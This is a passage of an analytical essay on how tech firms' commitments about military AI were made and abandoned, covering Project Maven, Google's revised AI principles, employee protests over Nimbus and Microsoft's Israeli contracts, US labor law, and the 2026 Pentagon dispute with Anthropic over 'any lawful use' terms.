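Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left and has been the main contractor since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir had worked for the military and intelligence agencies for years, so the work continued where fewer people were likely to object, as had happened with MIT's missile guidance laboratory.

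There is little evidence that Google's departure slowed Maven much. The company kept working for nine months after its announcement and helped with the transition, so the Pentagon had plenty of time to find replacements. The program may have lost some very good engineers, and perhaps some months, but any such loss is hard to see eight years later.

### Maven in 2026

Maven's main product is now the Maven Smart System, software that puts intelligence from many sources on a single map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video from drones and satellites. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result, all in the same program. The software also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer questions and look for patterns in the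 data.

CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. In May 2026, while arguing for more money, Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". Neither number shows how many of the targets were correctly identified or how many civilians died.

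The program is also far larger than the one Google left. Stanley counted more than 50,000 users. CSIS estimated about 80,000, but it extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so the official count is probably closer. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. By then the military was using it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027 for Maven and a companion battle-management system. In September its AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Croxton's *Maven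 is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

The employees who objected in 2018 were mostly right about where Maven was heading. Google called it non-offensive, which may have been fair for a pilot project that labeled video, but people now use the same program for every step from spotting a target to striking it. The academics predicted that human review would disappear, but according to published descriptions, it has not so far. People still check the software's labels and order the strikes, although they must have much less time for each target when the system handles a thousand in a day.

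### Google and the Pentagon afterwards

Google's withdrawal damaged its standing with the military. In March 2019, the month the contract ended, the top US general, Joseph Dunford, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Many in Washington resented that the company would do research in China while refusing to help its own country's armed forces with Maven.

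The Pentagon nevertheless went back to Google. In March 2026 it announced that Google's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would automate routine work for its three million personnel. The agents would start on unclassified networks, and talks about classified ones had already begun, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). The Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic, whose Claude models Maven was using. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had depended on one AI supplier and would never do so again. Officials who still distrusted Google because of 2018 therefore had a strong reason to buy from it.

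The agreement on classified networks, over which Turner resigned, followed in April. Google never took back the Maven contract, but its wider reluctance to do defense work lasted less than eight years. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, was not surprised that the new deal upset employees. They had not expected to be working for a defense contractor, she said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), and "suddenly they are". She thought they would find it harder to resist than her colleagues had, partly because Google had responded to Maven by shutting down many of the internal mailing lists where employees had organized.

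## Published principles and how they are changed

After the Maven protest, Google published AI Principles that included a promise not to build weapons. It removed that promise on February 4, 2025. Google could do this without anyone's permission because a published principle is an organization's own statement to the public about what it will or will not do.

Other commitments are harder to get out of. A promise to a named party gives that party a reason to complain if it is broken, and perhaps a way to retaliate. The researchers who boycotted KAIST, for example, could have resumed the boycott if its president had broken his assurance to them. Both parties must consent to change a contract term, and either can sue over a breach, but they can also agree to drop the term whatever anyone else thinks. A company can't repeal a law, and because the law also binds its competitors, obeying it doesn't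 mean losing business to a less scrupulous rival.

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that Google's reversal shows why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. That is hard to dispute, but legislatures act slowly, and some voluntary commitments have lasted for decades.

### What makes a commitment hard to abandon

Five conditions help:

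- Specific wording. If people who disagree about military work would still agree on which projects a rule forbids, managers can't easily reinterpret it.
- A named decision-maker. Staff then know whom to persuade, and somebody has to answer for a bad decision.
- Notice before a change, so that people who rely on the commitment can object while it might still help.
- Disclosure of exceptions. An organization that makes exceptions in secret can abandon a rule without ever deleting it.
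- Someone outside the organization who can enforce the commitment, such as a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract.

Stanford's ban on classified research has lasted since 1969 without an outside enforcer, though it is clearly worded and has good disclosure. Michigan's weapons clause was vaguer and was dropped in 1987 after an open dispute. Advance notice of a change gives people a chance to oppose it but does not guarantee that they will succeed.

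### The 2018 clauses

Google (2021) says it began work on an ethical charter in 2017, before the Maven protest. But it published no principles until June 2018, two months after Diane Greene apologized to staff for signing the Maven contract without having any in place. The protest therefore probably sped up the work and may well have shaped the result.

The document set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and listed applications that Google would not pursue. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It made the same promise about technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The list also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose violated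 widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons clause clearly ruled out missile-guidance software, but it is much less clear whether it ruled out Maven. Labeling drone footage helps people find targets, which could count as directly facilitating injury, but Google could answer that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. A general tool, such as cloud computing or a language model, does not have injury as its principal purpose, however an army uses it. The word "implementation" might have covered such a tool once an army built it into a weapon, but Google did not define the word.

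The surveillance clause was even vaguer. Most governments spy, but they disagree about what is acceptable, and Google did not specify which norms it meant.

Google also said it would keep working with militaries in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which gave anyone who read the whole document some warning that it might change.

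### The internal review

Google set up a review to apply the principles to new projects, products and deals. Six months later, it described three groups of reviewers. A "responsible innovation" team that included ethicists, lawyers and social scientists made the first assessment. Senior experts from around the company advised, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares the method to case law, with earlier decisions serving as precedents for later ones.

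The groups completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and some affected Google's decisions. For example, the company decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition tool until it had worked through the policy questions.

Outsiders could rarely see how the reviewers treated military work. One exception was Kent Walker's leaked 2019 email, which showed that the reviewers had let Maven's new contractor use Google's ordinary cloud service. That decision fits the wording of the weapons clause.

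The executives at the top of the process were also responsible for the company's revenue. Google had promised to complement the process with an external advisory group. It announced one in March 2019 but dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of the members. The responsible innovation team later lost its leader and was restructured, according to We Count's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarizes a WIRED report.

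### The revision of February 2025

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. Most of the post's first half covered an annual report and an update to the company's safety framework. It then introduced three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

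Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* pointed out that Google's post did not mention that the company had removed its list of forbidden applications. The Washington Post noticed the removal and found an archived copy showing that the list was still online on January 30, according to TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance*.

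In place of the list, Google said it would assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It said its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would also consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available general-purpose technology.

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and there was a global competition to lead in it. They thought companies and democratic governments should work together in this competition, including on national security. Hassabis added in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that many companies now offered capable models, not only a few firms like Google.

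Other models are available, so a refusal by Google would probably deprive an army of less today than in 2018, but that doesn't show that Google should supply the army itself.

Google may also have had political reasons. The change came weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration (AFP in Fortune, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared ill-treatment by the administration if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. Walker told staff that he, Hassabis, Manyika and others had begun work on the revision in 2024. If they started before the November election, fear of the new administration can't be the whole explanation. Google also wanted the business, and it won its $200 million Pentagon contract five months after the revision.

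Employees could object only after the section had been removed. At a companywide meeting in Paris the following week, Pichai read out an AI-written summary of their questions, which ended "Why did we remove this section?" Walker replied that some of the strict prohibitions "don't jibe well with the more nuanced conversations that we're having now", according to NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has 'all the ingredients'*. No protest on the scale of the Maven letter followed.

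Human Rights Watch said it was unclear how far Google had ever followed the old principles, but noted that workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project. A year later, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that more than 160 Google employees had joined OpenAI staff in an open letter supporting limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Google had promised something close to these limits until the year before.

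### Whether the principles "haven't changed"

Hassabis denied that anything fundamental had changed, telling Axios, "We're the same people who we were yesterday". In April 2025, Perrigo (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on military work in order to build human-level AI. Hassabis said no, and that "nothing's changed about our principles". In his view, their basis had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

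Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the 2026 Pentagon agreement, thinks this is plainly false. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, and that people decide case by case when they have no principle. On his last day he pointed out the discrepancy in an internal channel, where he says many colleagues expressed disappointment.

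Hassabis is right that the balancing test was not new. The 2018 document applied it to technologies with a material risk of harm, and listed as another factor whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something custom. But the weapons and surveillance clauses had no balancing test, so Google could not build a weapon however large the benefits seemed. The new text allows it to if the benefits seem large enough, so Turner is right that the principles changed.

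A better defense of the revision is that the old rule was a bad one. Hassabis makes a version of this argument in a passage that Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind. He thought it unrealistic to fix bright lines years in advance because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The weapons clause arguably drew one in the wrong place. Read literally, it would have stopped Google from helping an invaded country shoot down the bombers attacking its cities, because doing so would injure their crews. Many people who dislike military AI would make an exception for that.

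But Google could have written that exception into the clause and explained it. Instead it removed the clause, and its new test requires far more trust in whoever weighs the benefits against the harms. Turner asks how Google can do this for military uses it doesn't know about, and under the 2026 agreement on classified networks it often won't know about them.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis asked for something stronger than a published principle. Perrigo reports that he obtained a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo described the pledge to him as a contract he had signed, Hassabis did not dispute it. The terms are not public. TIME reports that the protection "quietly disappeared" after several corporate restructurings, and Google now sells DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the United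 States and Israel. It is unclear who agreed to drop the protection, or when.

A company should find it much harder to abandon a clause in a contract of sale than a promise on its website, but only if the other party is willing and able to enforce the clause. Once Google owned DeepMind, DeepMind was in no position to sue it. DeepMind's founders might have been able to object as sellers, depending on the terms, but by 2025 the best known of them was defending the military work.

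Hassabis also spent years negotiating for safeguards that would not depend on trust. According to Turner, he tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, and Pichai refused. Hassabis then concluded that even a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that it would be better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in their decisions. In 2025 he told Axios that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the tradeoffs.

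Hassabis may be right about boards, but people change jobs. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman in August 2026, and Jeff Dean, the one Google executive who had publicly supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, left to start a company. Hassabis remains in a senior position, but employees who had relied on Dean to speak up inside Google can no longer do so.

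### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses

OpenAI changed its position on military work a year before Google did. Its usage policies, which its customers must follow, had prohibited "military and warfare" uses. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI rewrote the policies without that phrase, and The Intercept reported the omission two days later. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that were easier to apply. It kept a ban on using its products to harm people or to develop or use weapons, and said some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools, fit its mission.

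The old wording was blunt but fairly easy to apply, because people can usually tell whether a customer is military. The new wording requires them to decide what counts as a weapon or as harm. OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change, since the old ban seemed to rule out helping a military defend its hospitals' computers. But the revision removed the obstacle to much larger military contracts.

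In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. The Washington Post reported that some employees objected in internal discussions. They asked how OpenAI could stop Anduril from using the technology against crewed aircraft, and one thought the company was playing down the significance of working with a weapons maker. Executives replied that the work was limited to defensive systems. Other employees supported the deal, and it went ahead.

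A year earlier, the objectors could have cited OpenAI's ban on military use. Without that ban, they had to argue about whether a counter-drone system is a weapon and whether it would stay defensive, and OpenAI's management would decide both questions.

By February 2026 OpenAI was seeking limits in its contracts instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company would ask the Pentagon to exclude uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

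### The drone contest

Google has withdrawn from at least one weapons-related project since it removed the weapons clause. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but that the company told the government on February 11 it was dropping out. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

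The contest was close to what the 2018 clause had forbidden. Software would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for the drones. Later stages involved sharing information about targets and controlling the drones from "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's article. The Pentagon chose OpenAI and other companies to compete. It did not select Anthropic, which had applied after judging that its proposal stayed within its own limits on autonomous weapons.

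Staff pressure may have contributed, but there is little evidence of it. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* reports that Google withdrew after an open letter from hundreds of its researchers, but they sent that letter on April 27, more than ten weeks after the withdrawal. Some of the employees working on the bid were disappointed by the withdrawal. It is also unclear who made the decision. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the ethics review.

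The ethics review seems more likely to be the main reason, though both could be true. It would be odd to discover a staff shortage a few weeks after entering, and TechSpot reports that in January a DeepMind executive had told staff the company was "leaning more" into national security work.

The withdrawal is good evidence that Google's reviewers could still stop a project after the published prohibition was gone. It is also consistent with the agreement on classified networks that Google made two months later, in April. The drone contest would presumably have required custom work for a weapon, while a spokesperson defended the April agreement as giving the Pentagon access to existing models, not developing custom ones. Google may therefore still have a working rule against building weapons to order, much like the narrowest reading of its 2018 clause. But it hasn't published one, and because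 its official reason for leaving the contest was resources, employees can't easily cite the decision as a precedent.

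## Petitions and walkouts that employers refused

Petitions can look more effective than they are because Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is much better known than the protests that failed. In the years after the withdrawal, staff at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other companies raised similar objections, but managers kept the contracts.

### The Army headset

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army. The HoloLens lays computer images over what the wearer sees, and many of its engineers had expected architects, surgeons and gamers to use it. The contract's stated aims included "increased lethality", and the Army wanted a version that could give soldiers thermal or night vision and record their marksmanship and heart rates in training.

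In February 2019 a group of employees wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They demanded that the company cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and publish a policy saying so, and appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. The last demand went further than the Maven letter, whose signers had asked Google to enforce its own rules. Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) gives the full text and reports that just over 50 anonymous employees were behind it. Within days the number had passed 250, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* (2019).

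Smith had already suggested that employees with ethical objections could move to other work. The signers answered that this did not help people who had built the HoloLens before the Army contract existed. Moving to another project would not remove their earlier work from the product.

Nadella responded on CNN that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". This is a reasonable argument against letting a company's staff decide how to equip an army. But the signers were also asking for a say in their own work, and the fact that an army is legitimate doesn't mean every engineer has a duty to supply it.

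The protest at Microsoft was much weaker than the one at Google. Fewer than one in 500 Microsoft employees signed, compared with about one in 20 at Google, and anonymous signers can't credibly threaten to resign. The contract was worth more than thirty times Google's share of Maven. Microsoft had also said publicly that it would keep working with the military, so giving in would have meant reversing its position.

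In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a follow-up production contract worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 the arms company Anduril took over leadership of the program from Microsoft. There is no sign that the protest contributed to this change.

### Police and immigration contracts

Tech workers were protesting against police and immigration contracts at the same time, with similar results. In the summer of 2018, more than 100 Microsoft employees objected to the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling facial recognition to the police, according to Task & Purpose. About 650 Salesforce employees asked their chief executive to reconsider a contract with the border agency. All three companies kept the customers. In 2019, hundreds of employees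 of Wayfair, an online furniture store, walked out over a $200,000 sale of beds and other furniture for a migrant detention center. Their managers replied that Wayfair would sell to any customer acting within the law. They refused even though the sale was trivial for a company of that size, perhaps because they did not want to set a precedent of letting staff choose the customers. Amazon did pause police use of its facial recognition in June 2020, but that was during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

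### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry announced that Google and Amazon would supply cloud computing to the whole government, including the defense establishment, under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Google said the contract would run for seven years and that Israel could extend it to as many as 23. According to Israeli officials, the companies are not allowed to refuse service to any part of the government, including the military, or to stop the service because of a boycott.

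These terms left managers with few concessions to offer. Google had been able to let its short Maven contract expire, but Nimbus would run until about 2028, and Google may have had no legal way to refuse to serve the Israeli army before then.

In October 2021 several hundred employees of the two companies published an anonymous letter asking their employers to drop the contract. When managers did not respond, employees and two outside advocacy groups started a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, which more than 200 Google workers eventually joined. One outspoken opponent, the marketing manager Ariel Koren, said that Google had given her 17 days to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her job. She called this retaliation and complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on workplace organizing. The board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence,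 and she resigned in 2022.

Google answered the campaign by saying that Nimbus was "not directed at" classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Yet in February 2024 the head of Israel's cyber directorate said that "phenomenal things are happening in battle" because of the Nimbus cloud. Both statements could be true, because an army can make great use of ordinary data storage and image recognition even if the supplier did not design them for fighting. The New York Times later reported that Google's lawyers had worried, months before the company signed, that its services could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank.

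On April 16, 2024, dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50, according to the organizers.

Google said it had fired only people directly involved in the protests over its Israeli contract. In a complaint to the labor board, the fired workers said Google had punished even "perceived participation" in a peaceful protest. Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* (2024) reports that they wanted their jobs back and that the board set no timetable for the case.

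That June more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon until the companies withdrew from Nimbus, much as physicists had refused missile-defense money in 1985. The companies kept the contract, and opposition to it has continued. The 2026 union drive at DeepMind included demands about Israel.

### What US labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board's examples mostly concern pay and conditions. In one, from its *Protected Concerted Activity*, staff at an urgent care center wrote to ask the owner to reconsider a planned 10% wage cut. The owner fired two of them, and the board ordered back pay and offers of reinstatement.

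Employees who protest against a customer have a weaker claim to legal protection, because they are usually trying to protect people outside the company. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that employees may act together on issues beyond their own workplace. It also held that the law stops protecting them when the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak, but it didn't say exactly when that happens.

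Protesters try to present the customer as part of their working conditions. The fired Nimbus protesters told the National Labor Relations Board that their protest was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". The argument is plausible, because what people have to build is surely one of the conditions of their job. But if judges accepted it in full, it would cover almost any objection to a customer, so they have some reason to resist it.

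The board has sometimes read the law broadly. According to a summary from the Montana Department of Labor & Industry, it once ruled that employees who spoke up for unpaid interns were not acting for their own mutual aid, then reversed itself, reasoning that employees who help non-employees may also be trying to help themselves. Those interns worked alongside the employees, though, and a Google engineer has a much more distant connection to people in Gaza.

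Since 1939 the Supreme Court has allowed employers to fire strikers who seize company premises. So an employee who occupied Kurian's office would probably have a harder time challenging a dismissal than one who had only signed a letter.

In 2019, Google employees Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman organized coworkers against any contract with US Customs and Border Protection. Google fired all three that November, along with a fourth activist, Laurence Berland, and accused the four of abusing their access to internal systems.

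The labor board's December 2020 complaint against Google left out the three workers who had opposed the border work, according to CBS News. Tech Newsday's *Google ‘arguably violated’ Law By Firing Workers, Says NLRB* (2021) reports that the agency's acting head of prosecutions decided in May 2021 to include them because Google had "arguably violated" the law. A new president had taken office in between, so the workers' protection seems to have depended partly on who was running the agency.

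The trial began that August. The judge ordered Kent Walker, then Google's chief legal officer, to answer questions, and ordered the company to produce more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as privileged. Google settled in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, and the judge never ruled on whether the law protects a protest against a customer. According to KTVZ, a Google spokesperson said afterwards that the company had always supported employees' right to speak about "working conditions", which didn't settle whether that right covers such protests.

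Even workers who win may gain little. The board can order an employer to rehire someone with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). Kathryn Spiers, another engineer in the settlement, concluded that "there is no real recourse" against a company willing to fight in court (quoted in Masmoudi, 2022).

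Some engineers lack even this protection. In February 2026 the board dropped its case over engineers SpaceX fired after an open letter. Claims Journal (2026) explains that a different labor law, written for railroads and airlines, has no equivalent right to collective action.

### How employers changed after 2018

Google had been an unusually easy place to organize. Staff could question executives at weekly meetings, read many of each other's documents and argue on internal message boards. By the end of 2019, executives had stopped the weekly meetings, restricted access to documents and discouraged political discussion, according to Fortune (2019). Google had also hired a consulting firm known for opposing unions. Berland testified that he had tracked colleagues' calendars to find out what role the firm was playing in suppressing internal criticism.

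Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer, told Fortune that the company closed many mailing lists after Maven and also shut down its internal social network. She also thought that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers.

Two days after the Nimbus sit-ins, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ended a long memo about restructuring, *Building for our AI future*, by warning staff that "this is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He also said he wanted to preserve Google's culture of open discussion. But it is hard to object to a military contract without debating politics, so a rule like this mostly protects decisions management has already made. Plenty of employees probably still welcomed the memo, since many people would rather not argue about a war at work.

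Employers also became quicker to fire people. Google is not known to have fired anyone for signing the Maven letter. In 2019 it put Rivers and Berland on leave before firing them, which gave their colleagues time to organize a protest. In 2024 it fired the first 28 Nimbus protesters within a day. The cases aren't quite comparable, because occupying an executive's office is much more disruptive than signing a letter. But in October 2024 Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr, an engineer, the day after he organized a vigil on its campus for people killed in Gaza, according to his account in the magazine In These Times, titled *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

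Quickly firing organizers makes it harder for them to recruit colleagues and scares other employees, but it doesn't necessarily silence the organizers. Many of those fired kept campaigning from outside, where their former employer could no longer discipline them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Nasr had helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a group of Microsoft employees who wanted the company to end its business with the Israeli military. The group took its name from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft fired several of the protesters, then met a small part of their demand in September 2025.

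Microsoft (2025) reported in May that a review by an internal team and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken the company's terms of service. The company had begun the review after employees and the public raised concerns about press reports. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, so the lack of evidence was not very reassuring.

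On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, and that the system was reportedly designed to analyze millions of calls a day. On August 15 Microsoft announced a second review and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling.

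Later that month protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and on August 26 some of them occupied Brad Smith's office. Police arrested seven people, according to LeadDev. By August 28 Microsoft had fired four employees over the protests, including two who had taken part in the sit-in (The Times of Israel, *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*, 2025).

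On September 25, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. It had therefore disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit used.

The journalists seem to deserve most of the credit. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself, because it doesn't look at its customers' content. He did not credit the protesters, but that proves little, since a company would be unlikely to want to credit people it had just fired. AFSC, a Quaker organization that also opposes such contracts, provides stronger evidence. Its *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* says that the press revelations "sparked" the decision.

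The order of events also suggests that the journalists prompted Microsoft to act. Staff had been protesting since at least October 2024, and The Associated Press had already reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure, but Microsoft's first review had cleared its customer. In August the journalists alleged a specific use that Microsoft's terms prohibited. The encampment and sit-in came after the second review had begun, so they can't have caused it, though they may have made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter.

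Staff probably helped in less visible ways. Their complaints contributed to the first review, after which Microsoft said publicly that the ministry had followed the rules. That made the later revelations more embarrassing. The Guardian also relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, who may have achieved more than the employees who occupied Smith's office.

Microsoft's terms of service help explain why its change of position between May and September was so limited, but not why it happened, since the terms had been in force all along. In May Microsoft said that they forbade any use that "inflicts harm on individuals" or affects people in a way the law prohibits. Read literally, the first rule would forbid most of what an army does in a war, yet Microsoft found no breach of it. It acted on a narrower rule, against mass surveillance of civilians, which was much easier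 to apply to a store of intercepted phone calls. It continued to sell the ministry software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The protesters had wanted all of these sales to stop.

The surveillance may well have continued. Israeli military officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that its operations had not suffered. They would probably have said this even if it were untrue, but Microsoft's summary also cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Berger notes that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially foreign ones.

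In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities. In December shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National (2026). The following June, Microsoft published its final summary, in which it promised to better review national security contracts before signing them and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Two months later, organizers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The new channel is of little use to them because it takes reports of practices that may violate Microsoft's policies, which allow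 the company to sell to armies.

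## Restrictions written into contracts, and the 2026 dispute over "any lawful use"

A contract restriction limits what the customer may do with the technology. The supplier can't delete it on its own, the way Google deleted its weapons clause, but the customer has to agree to it. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped agreeing to such restrictions and told AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and began removing its models.

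Four questions largely settle what a restriction is worth:

- Does the wording create a duty, or only express a hope?
- Can the supplier see what the customer does?
- Can the supplier refuse a particular use, or withdraw?
- If the limit depends on what is lawful, who decides that?

Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance by switching off services to the Israeli military, but it couldn't see the surveillance and learned of it from a newspaper.

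### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Most public information about the company's later negotiations with the Pentagon comes from evidence in its lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized that evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

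Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026, those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A better model might resolve that objection. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That objection would become stronger as models improved.

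The wording was firm, but Anthropic had no way to enforce it. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the model was running on military systems. When an interviewer later asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

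### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, traded draft language by email. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

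The Pentagon's best argument was about control during operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during combat.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Judge Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

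Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how Anthropic could be both a security risk and an essential supplier.

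Amodei refused in public on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In most earlier disputes, staff had tried to make their managers turn a customer away. Here management resisted the customer at the risk of losing the contract, though it wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon with two exceptions.

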